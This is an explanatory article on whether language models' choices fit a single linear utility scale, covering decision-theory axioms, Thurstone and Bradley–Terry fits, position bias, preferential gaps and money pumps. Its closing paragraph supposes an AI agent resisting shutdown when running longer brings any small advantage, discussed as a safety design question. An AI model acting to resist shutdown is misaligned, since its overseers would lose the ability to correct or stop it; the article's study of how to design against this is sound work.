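# Whether AI preferences can be represented by linear utility functions

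## What a linear utility function says about preferences

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that whichever of two options an agent prefers has the higher number. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Economists have described human choices with such functions since the nineteenth century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to summarise language models' choices and to train those models on human judgments.

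A utility function is linear when it is a weighted sum, for instance of the values of an option's possible outcomes or of its separate merits. Anyone who knows the weights can score a new option by adding up its parts, without asking the agent about it. But a weighted sum can represent only some patterns of preference, and an agent's choices may not follow one of them.

### From preferences to numbers

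An agent's preference relation records which options are at least as good as which others for that agent. The agent prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff represent this ranking, and so do 0, 99 and 100. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers carries information, so any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

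Averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless, so they can't be used to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

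Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived more than a ranking from preferences by considering lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and the traveller values lotteries by their average utility, then Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The result is a cardinal utility function, in which the relative distances between outcomes are meaningful as well as their order.

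The zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok falls at 4, and the scale represents the same traveller's preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to temperature. Since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale, and neither does "twice as good" on a cardinal utility scale. Mathematicians call the conversion between two such scales a positive linear transformation (multiply by a positive number, then add a constant). "Linear" here describes the conversion, so it applies to every cardinal utility function, including those that are not linear in money or in anything else an agent might want.

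### What a representation theorem establishes

A representation theorem gives conditions on a preference relation under which some utility function fits it exactly. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) calls the search for such conditions the central problem of mathematical decision theory. For options that involve no chance, the three standard conditions come from the economist Gérard Debreu.

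Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome, seems to violate transitivity. He would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because staying home would be cowardly. No assignment of utilities to the three options fits these choices, since home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher utility than the mountains, and the mountains a higher utility than home.

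Debreu's remaining condition, continuity, rules out sudden jumps in preference. If a series of options, each at least as good as B, converges on a final option, then that option is also at least as good as B. The same holds for options at most as good as B. As Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson explain in *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2001), completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to represent an agent's preferences when its options are finite or can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Continuity becomes relevant when options vary smoothly.

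The usual counterexample is an agent with a strict priority, such as one that ranks chatbot answers by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties. If both scores can be any real number, no utility function fits this ranking. It would have to give each safety level its own interval of the number line to hold the more and less helpful answers, and there are more safety levels than non-overlapping intervals on the line. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the function 101 × safety + helpfulness represents the ranking, because one extra point of safety outweighs any difference in helpfulness. So on a finite grid, a weighted sum can represent even a strict priority if the weights are unequal enough.

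How demanding completeness is depends on what "preference" means. If preferences are just choices, an agent that has to choose meets the condition automatically, as a language model does when it must answer "A" or "B". If preferences are judgments about which option is better, it seems quite possible for an agent to have preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. An agent with such a gap can still pick an option when forced to, so its choices can hide the gap.

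None of Debreu's three conditions makes utility a sum. For that, von Neumann and Morgenstern turned to preferences over lotteries and set out four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, for lotteries as for sure outcomes.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
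- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

For the traveller, independence means that if he prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, he also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Continuity here concerns small changes in probability, whereas Debreu's condition of the same name concerns small changes in the options. Continuity in probability rules out an agent that refuses any chance of a terrible outcome, however small, in return for a modest gain. Many people think they would refuse any risk of death for $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

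An agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if it always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a single function on outcomes. Most of this result comes from independence, which lets each branch of a lottery count separately. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries like the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, and that it has preferences over every mixture of every pair of lotteries, though an experimenter can record only a sample of these preferences.

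All this shows that an agent chooses as if it maximised a function, which doesn't mean that the agent contains one. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is a machine. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes taking a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, but these no longer describe his desires.

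Ramsey held instead that an agent's utilities are simply whatever numbers make sense of its preferences. On that view, the stricken Holmes would still have his old utilities. The dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict more choices of a kind already on record, but it does matter when the options are new. The function will then keep fitting only if whatever produces the choices keeps producing the same pattern, and the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

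### Five sums that share one name

Decision theorists often say "linear utility" when they mean expected utility. Economists use the same phrase for a consumer who values goods in proportion to their amounts. The table lists five sums that "linear" can refer to.

| Sum over | Usual name | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Linear in probabilities, or expected utility | U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) | An even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 0 is worth 5. |
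| Attributes | Additive in attributes | u = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) | An answer that earns 3 for accuracy and 2 for tone is worth 5. |
| Units of a good | Linear in quantity, or risk-neutral | u = a × q | If one saved hour is worth 2, ten saved hours are worth 20. |
| Time steps | Additive over time | U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | A reward of 1 at each of three steps, with γ = 0.9, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. |
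| People | Weighted sum of utilities | W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ | Two people with equal weights of 1 and utilities of 4 and −1 give a total of 3. |

In the row for time, r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number that shrinks later rewards. In the row for people, each w is the weight on one person's utility.

The first sum requires only the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The sum over attributes also requires what Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, calls value independence, which means that the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken by itself, the same probabilities. An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still violate value independence, for example by multiplying accuracy by clarity, so that a clear answer with no accuracy is worth nothing.

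In Fishburn's treatment, an attribute can also be whatever happens in a given year. The sum over time is then a sum over attributes, with one attribute per time step. In the table's formula, the weights also shrink at a constant rate.

Adding up utilities across people is difficult because different people's cardinal scales share no unit. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery, even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other merely thinks it the least bad option. Since their preferences are identical, deciding how much weight each traveller should get requires an assumption beyond those preferences.

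Machine-learning researchers also call some utility functions "linear in features". A model represents each option as a list of numbers, called features, and the utility function multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. This assumes both that the features' contributions add up and that each contribution is proportional to the feature's value.

People most often confuse linearity in probabilities with linearity in quantity. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already separated them in 1728, when he proposed that the utility of money is its square root. On his scale, $100 has utility 10, $25 has utility 5 and $0 has utility 0. A lottery that pays $100 with probability 1/2, and nothing otherwise, has utility 5. If the probability is halved to 1/4, the utility also halves, to 2.5, because it is linear in probabilities. But if the probability stays at 1/2 and the prize is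 halved to $50, the utility falls only to about 3.5, because it is not linear in money. An agent with this utility function would take a sure $26 over a coin flip for $100, though the coin flip pays $50 on average.

Cramer was trying to explain the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. The average payoff is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 and so on. Every term equals 1, so the sum is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear in money should therefore refuse to sell a ticket at any finite price, but most people would sell one for a small sum. If utility is instead the square root of the payoff, the ticket's expected utility is about 2.41, which is the utility of a sure $5.83.

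An AI system that turns down a gamble with a higher average payoff than the alternative is not risk-neutral in that payoff, but its refusal is not evidence against expected utility theory.

The curve also doesn't measure how strongly an agent feels about each amount. On Cramer's scale, $25 is halfway between $0 and $100 because the agent is indifferent between $25 and a coin flip that pays either $0 or $100. If asked which amount feels halfway, the same agent might say $40. Fishburn treats these as two separate scales, which rank guaranteed amounts in the same order but can rank lotteries differently.

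### Whose preferences the function describes

Discussions of AI preferences can concern three different holders of preferences, which are easy to confuse. For example, a company training a chatbot pays people to compare pairs of answers, and each of these people has their own preference relation. The company uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The finished chatbot also makes choices, such as when a researcher asks which of two outcomes it would rather bring about.

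People's preferences, the reward model's scores and the chatbot's choices can differ, so a utility function that fits one may not fit the others. Suppose seven in ten people prefer a certain short answer to a long one, but long answers won most of the other comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model may then score the long answer at 2.1 and the short one at 1.4, contrary to the majority's preference. The chatbot may still pick the short answer when a researcher asks it to choose between the two.

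The reward model is the most likely to mislead, because its scores are complete and transitive by construction. A reward model trained on Maurice's three choices will still produce three scores, and at least one of his choices will contradict them. The scores are therefore no evidence that the people whose choices it was trained on had a utility function. Training a chatbot to raise its average score also treats the scores as cardinal, but comparisons between sure options establish only an order, unless one adds an assumption about the noise in people's answers, as random utility models do.

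*Utility Engineering* (2025) collected language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, fitted a random utility model to them, and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the choices. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model, and larger language models violated transitivity less often. This is good evidence that a single scale describes the larger models' choices fairly well. But the fit gave each outcome a separate utility, so it did not test whether those utilities are sums over attributes, units, time steps or people.

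## Collecting an AI's choices and fitting a utility scale

Much recent work on language models' preferences follows the procedure of *Utility Engineering*, with small changes.

### Asking the questions

Researchers first write each option as a short text. *Utility Engineering* used 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Researchers then show the language model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The prompt allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, so this is a forced choice, in which the model can't decline or call the options equal.

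The prompt in *Utility Engineering* doesn't state that choosing one outcome rules out the other, and this omission can change what the answers mean. A language model asked to compare receiving $30 with a stranger's recovery from an illness might treat them as two pieces of good news, rather than decide whether to give up $30 to save a life. Researchers can make the trade-off clear by stating both results in each option, such as receiving $30 while the stranger dies.

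Next, the researchers swap the order of the options and ask again, because many language models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. They also repeat each version of the question, because a language model's output is partly random and its answer may change. *Utility Engineering* collected ten answers to each version in most of its experiments. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead read the probability of each answer directly from the language model's output. This gives choice rates without repetition, but it captures the answer before any reasoning, which might have changed it.

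Asking about every pair soon becomes impractical. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, and asking about each one ten times in each order would produce about 2.5 million answers. The researchers would learn nothing from many of these, since almost any language model will prefer the kayak to the asteroid. *Utility Engineering* therefore started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a provisional scale. It then asked about pairs that lay close together on that scale and whose options had appeared in few comparisons so far, refitted the scale, and repeated the process. With a similar method, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used 12,500 comparisons for 500 items, a tenth of the number of possible pairs.

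The researchers also keep some pairs out of the fit so that they can test it later. They should hold out whole pairs rather than single answers. If eight of the ten answers about a kayak and a horse go into the fit and the other two into the test, the test mostly checks whether the language model gives the same answer when asked again.

### Turning choice rates into distances

Suppose a language model picks option x over option y in 76% of its answers. An ordinal utility function would record only that x ranks above y. Random utility models also use the 76%. In these models, each option's utility varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average, and the language model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The closer the two averages are, the more often the order of the options reverses, so the choice rate indicates how far apart the averages are.

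*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces this approach to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment from 1927. In Thurstone's model, each option's utility follows a normal distribution:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Bradley and Terry's model, from 1952, uses a slightly different curve:

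P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₓ − θᵧ))

In this formula, θ (theta) is an option's utility. Suppose x's utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1. Thurstone's model divides 1 by √2 to get 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the language model should pick x about 76% of the time. Bradley and Terry's model gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If the difference is 2, the predictions rise to 92% and 88%, and if it is 0, both models predict 50%.

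To fit either model, a computer searches for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. If a language model picks A over B 76% of the time, and B over C 76% of the time, Thurstone's model with unit variances can assign the options utilities of 2, 1 and 0. It predicts that the language model will pick A over C 92% of the time. If the real rate is 60%, no three utilities reproduce all three rates, so the fitted utilities can only approximate them.

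*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gave every item the same variance, whereas *Utility Engineering* estimated a separate one for each outcome. Separate variances allow choices about a vaguely worded outcome to be noisier than others, but they double the number of parameters to estimate.

The last step is to check the fit on the held-out pairs. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the language model more often picked the option with the higher fitted utility. Guessing would score 50%.

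### The 2025 results and newer models

*Utility Engineering* applied this procedure to 18 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To measure transitivity, the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles like Maurice's. The largest language models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets. Choosing by coin flip would produce them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels.

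These early results came from language models that are now several generations old, but the fit is also good in newer ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted Thurstone's model to seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on four sets of outcomes. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%. However, offering the language models outcomes with high fitted utilities did not lead them to write better.

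The decline in cycles is less certain. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of questions or work tasks and had them start on whichever they chose. With questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), and the trend weakened only slightly, to −0.60, when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. With work tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25 across 13 models, which is too weak to distinguish from no trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence on work tasks may therefore come from weaker models choosing by position.

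There is also evidence that one scale isn't enough. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight language models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed, they found more inconsistency than a single scale could produce if every option had the same amount of noise. A mixture of several scales, with each answer drawn from one of them, often predicted held-out pairs better. The test doesn't fully cover fits like the one in *Utility Engineering*, where noise can differ between outcomes. But Chawla and colleagues also found cases where a language model usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x, which different amounts of noise can't explain.

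These findings are compatible with high accuracy. A fit that predicts 94.4% of pairs correctly still gets about one in eighteen wrong, and those errors may follow a pattern.

### Whether forced choice creates the preferences

Forced answers can hide indifference and preferential gaps, so critics object that the method may create the preferences it reports. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated one of the comparisons from *Utility Engineering* but let the language model answer that it was indifferent. The main findings did not replicate.

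In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. These answers could be sensible, since whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case. In concrete dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose a side, but versions of Mistral's 8B model still gave neutral answers nearly every time.

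The non-neutral answers seem to be informative. When Mahajan and colleagues forced Llama 3.1 405B to choose between abstract values, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers about the abstract values and ranked the values by the remaining choices, the correlation rose to about 0.7. So forced choice probably reveals some firm preferences in a language model, but mixes them with answers that mean very little.

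Critics also point out that a model's choice can depend on the order of the options. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which language models chose between two texts. In the median run, the model chose a different text for 40% of the items when the two texts swapped places, and this share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was an estimated 257 times as likely to choose the first of two equally attractive work tasks as the second. The effect was much smaller in GPT 5.4, which would choose the second task an estimated 61% of the time.

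*Utility Engineering* answers both objections by arguing that a language model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking "A". GPT-4o, for instance, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which a random utility model treats as equal utility. It also made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate on held-out pairs.

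The car example is persuasive, and choices between gambles provide similar evidence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mattered mainly when the two options were close in utility. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence, because averaging the two orders would also improve the fit if a language model had clear preferences and a fixed bias towards the first option. The bias would favour each option in one order and disfavour it in the other.

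Averaging also hides differences that matter. The table shows how five kinds of behaviour lead to only three averages, two of them almost equal.

| Behaviour | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers x, with a very strong pull to the first option | 99.9% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
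| Prefers x, with no pull | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Prefers x, with a moderate pull to the first option | 95% | 57% | 76% |

The third row uses Bradley and Terry's model, with a utility difference of 1 and a pull as strong as Llama 3.3 70B's. Without the pull, a language model with this utility difference would pick x 73% of the time. With the pull, its answers would usually look like indifference if it were asked ten times in each order.

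Averaging a language model's answers can produce a ranking that doesn't appear in any single set of questions. Wasson and colleagues asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of short scenarios and presenting each pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed either the ranking of moral principles or where the answers failed to form a ranking. In one set, it moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking. When the researchers averaged over all sets and orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The averages combined different scenarios as well as different orders, so order explains only part of this mismatch.

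Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting results for the two orders separately, along with the share of pairs in which the choice changes. Wang and colleagues added a constant to Bradley and Terry's model to keep the effect of being listed first out of the fitted utilities. A single constant is only an approximation if position matters more when the options are close. Chawla and colleagues added a fixed chance that the language model picks at random, because language models sometimes write that they are picking at random when they face hard ethical questions.

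Letting a language model reason before it answers may also reduce position bias. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that reasoned had a much smaller bias on average than those that didn't, though many of them were also newer and more capable.

### What the distances mean

The distances on a fitted scale come from noise in the choices. They measure how consistently a language model picks one option over another, which may not match how much better that option is. For example, a model will probably pick $1,001 over $1,000 every time because the comparison is easy. A scale fitted to those choices alone would put the two sums far apart. But if each sum is compared with a kayak, the model will choose each sum over the kayak at almost the same rate, which would put the sums next to each other.

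The distances also depend on which curve the researchers choose. Suppose a language model picks one option over a second 76% of the time and over a third 92% of the time. Thurstone's model with unit variances and Bradley and Terry's model rank the three options the same way, but the gap to the third option is twice the gap to the second in Thurstone's model and about 2.1 times the gap to the second in Bradley and Terry's.

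Accuracy on held-out pairs can't show which distances between utilities are right, because it depends only on which option is predicted to be chosen more often. A prediction of 55% counts as correct even if the language model picked that option 95% of the time. Comparing the predicted rates with the observed ones, as Chawla and colleagues did, is a stricter test of the fit, but it tests the utilities and the assumed noise together.

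For the same reason, good predictions don't show that utility is linear in any of the five senses. Consider four chatbot answers: one neither accurate nor clear, one only clear, one only accurate, and one both. Suppose one agent gives them utilities of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and another gives them 0, 1, 1.5 and 4. The first agent adds the values of clarity and accuracy, while the second gives a bonus for having both. Both agents rank the answers in the same order, so a fitted scale with that order would predict either agent's choices with 100% accuracy.

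A good fit can also hide strange responses to changes in the options. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied options step by step and found that a language model's choices could contain no cycles across 21 pairs and still not shift steadily in one direction. GLM-4.5 Base passed the test for steady shifts only 10% of the time, although its choices were statistically predictable in 99% of cases.

Testing whether utilities follow a particular sum requires options designed for that test, such as lotteries or different amounts of the same good. *Utility Engineering* ran separate experiments with both.

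## Testing whether a single utility scale exists

A linear utility function gives each option one total, so it can't represent an agent whose preferences don't fit on a single scale. Preference cycles and preferential gaps both rule out such a scale. Researchers can count cycles, and the largest language models in *Utility Engineering* produced very few. Gaps are harder to find because a model that is forced to choose will pick an option even when it has no preference.

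### Telling a gap from indifference

In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), someone has a preferential gap between an apple and an orange, meaning that they don't prefer either but aren't indifferent. Adding ten cents to the apple would reveal the difference. An indifferent person, who regards the two fruits as exactly equally good, would now prefer the apple with the ten cents, but someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference.

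If an agent prefers A+ to A, but prefers neither A nor A+ to B, then it is not indifferent between A and B. This inference, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument, assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, and people can violate that assumption without having a gap in their preferences. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. These preferences fit the pattern, with one lump as A, three as A+ and two as B, but the drinker is indifferent between two lumps and either of the other amounts. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which this test and two related ones reveal incomplete preferences in *Small amendment arguments*.

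The same test could settle whether GPT-4o was really indifferent between $3,000 and a car, as *Utility Engineering* concluded. If it was, it should lean towards the money at $3,200 and towards the car at $2,800. If its preferences have a gap there instead, small changes in either direction should make no difference.

Language models' choices are noisy, so researchers would need to try a range of sums. Suppose GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, its choices follow Bradley and Terry's model, and each extra $500 adds 1 to the utility of the money. It should then choose the money 60% of the time at $3,200, 73% at $3,500 and 88% at $4,000. If there were a gap, the rate would stay near 50% over a range of sums and rise only beyond it. A strong tendency to choose the first option can have the same effect, so researchers should measure that tendency separately, for instance by offering two identical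 options.

Training data for chatbots has the same limitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who compare chatbot answers must usually state a preference and can't call two answers incomparable. A fully rational person with competing aims can then seem irrational, because their forced choices vary with whichever aim weighs more at the time.

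### Several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can exactly represent the preferences of an agent with gaps. The agent finds one option at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high. If some functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher, the agent has a gap. Robert Aumann began the search for a theorem of this kind in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved one in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). They showed that preferences over lotteries have such a representation if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, given a technical condition on the set of possible prizes.

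*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose this person has two utility functions, one that gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, and another that reverses the weights. The table also shows a single scale with equal weights.

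| Option | Freedom | Security | Utility if freedom weighs more | Utility if security weighs more | Utility with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Move | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Move, with a better job | 0 | 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Go to a third country | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The two functions rank staying and moving differently, even with the better job. Both would rank moving higher only if its security score were above 15, and both would rank staying higher only if that score were below about 6.7. The equal-weights scale rates staying and moving as equally good, so it wrongly predicts that the better job will persuade this person to move. If the person chose each option half the time when forced to choose, a random utility model would make the same wrong prediction.

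Each function in the set is linear in probabilities, so an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still satisfy independence. A coin flip between staying and moving has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, and the third country scores 4.5 on both, so the person prefers the coin flip. Oddly, though, they don't prefer either of the flip's possible outcomes to the third country. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a rule against such preferences: an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that, if the range of options is rich enough, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this rule and independence.

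### Money pumps

The main argument that a rational agent must have a single utility scale is that others could exploit an agent without one. Suppose an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The academic starts with the contract for the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and $20 to return to the full one. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

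This is a money pump, but an agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid this version. The academic can foresee that becoming an associate professor will lead to paying for the original contract, and so stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson therefore arranges the offers differently. Call the full, associate and assistant professorships A, B and C.

1. The dean offers to let the academic keep A for good, for a small fee.
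2. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, for good.
3. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C.

The academic would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is effectively a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying a small fee to keep A and ending up with B. The academic prefers A to B by more than the fee, so paying is the better choice, even though refusing all three offers would have let the academic keep A for free.

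Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose an agent holds the apple and has a gap between it and the orange, so that adding or subtracting a cent or two doesn't make it prefer either one. An exploiter could offer to replace the apple with a choice between the orange and the apple minus a cent. The agent might accept and then pick the apple minus a cent, but its preferences don't require it to. Gustafsson constructs a sequence of offers in which the agent does have to pay if it follows a rule of precaution. Under this rule, the agent can't continue past an offer if doing so could leave it with something worse than that offer and can't lead to anything it prefers.

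1. The agent can pay one cent and keep the apple for good, or go on.
2. It can pay two cents and keep the apple for good, or go on.
3. It can swap the apple for the orange for good, or go on.
4. It can swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent, or keep the apple.

At the fourth offer the agent has no preference, so it might pay for the orange. Under the rule of precaution, it therefore takes the free orange at the third offer. At the second offer, it has no preference between paying two cents for the apple and later getting the orange, so it might pay the two cents. To avoid that risk, it pays one cent at the first offer, though it could have kept the apple for nothing.

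The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that this argument depends on how the agent chooses over time. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount his view, the agent can avoid the money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. At the fourth offer, it has already turned down a free orange, so it won't pay for one. Knowing this in advance, it can safely refuse every offer and keep the apple. It never has to act against a preference, because it had none between the apple and the orange minus a cent. Petersen has since formalized this idea as a rule of choice and argued that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

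Gustafsson rejects such rules because he thinks only the options still available should matter, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. By the fourth offer, the free orange is gone, so in his view having turned it down should not affect the choice. The rule of precaution depends on this principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that if remembering a refused offer protects an agent without compromising its preferences, that is a reason to doubt the principle.

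Other critics reply that an agent following Thornley's rule gradually fills in the gaps in its preferences. Once it has turned down the orange, it behaves as if it preferred the apple to the orange minus a cent. An agent that faces many uncertain trades may have to fill in these gaps in advance or risk doing worse than it could have. This reply is partly persuasive, but it doesn't show that the agent has a single utility scale. Two agents with the same initial preferences could fill in their gaps differently if they received the same offers in a different order, and a scale fitted to one agent's choices would then mispredict the other's.

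Some AI safety researchers have also claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or lose out by its own standards. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and does not concern exploitation, while money-pump arguments rest on premises that people can reject. The disagreement is partly about terminology. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) notes that representation theorems count as coherence theorems if the term covers any result connecting axioms of rationality with expected utility. The substantive dispute is over completeness. Gustafsson uses completeness in his arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity, though his money-pump argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't need it.

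For language models, the dispute depends partly on memory. A model can follow Thornley's rule only if it has a record of what it turned down, and it has no such record if each offer comes in a new conversation. An agent with several utility functions could also protect itself by picking one at random before the first offer and using it throughout. If it picked a new one for each offer, it would lose this protection. The person in the emigration example might then swap the better job abroad for staying, and swap staying for the ordinary job abroad. The mixture of scales that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models also lacks this protection, because it draws a scale separately for each answer.

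### Incommensurable values and gaps by design

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for comparing their worth. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They accept that a single scale can work within a narrow task, where people are often willing to trade values off, but they doubt that one can cover a whole life. An AI system that used such a scale anyway might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had decided what they wanted.

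Thornley suggested in 2024 that AI systems could also be given preferential gaps on purpose. An agent could have complete preferences about how to do its work but gaps between being shut down earlier and later. Indifference about when it was shut down would not be enough, because any small advantage of running longer would give the agent a reason to resist. With a wide enough gap, a small advantage would not give it that reason.

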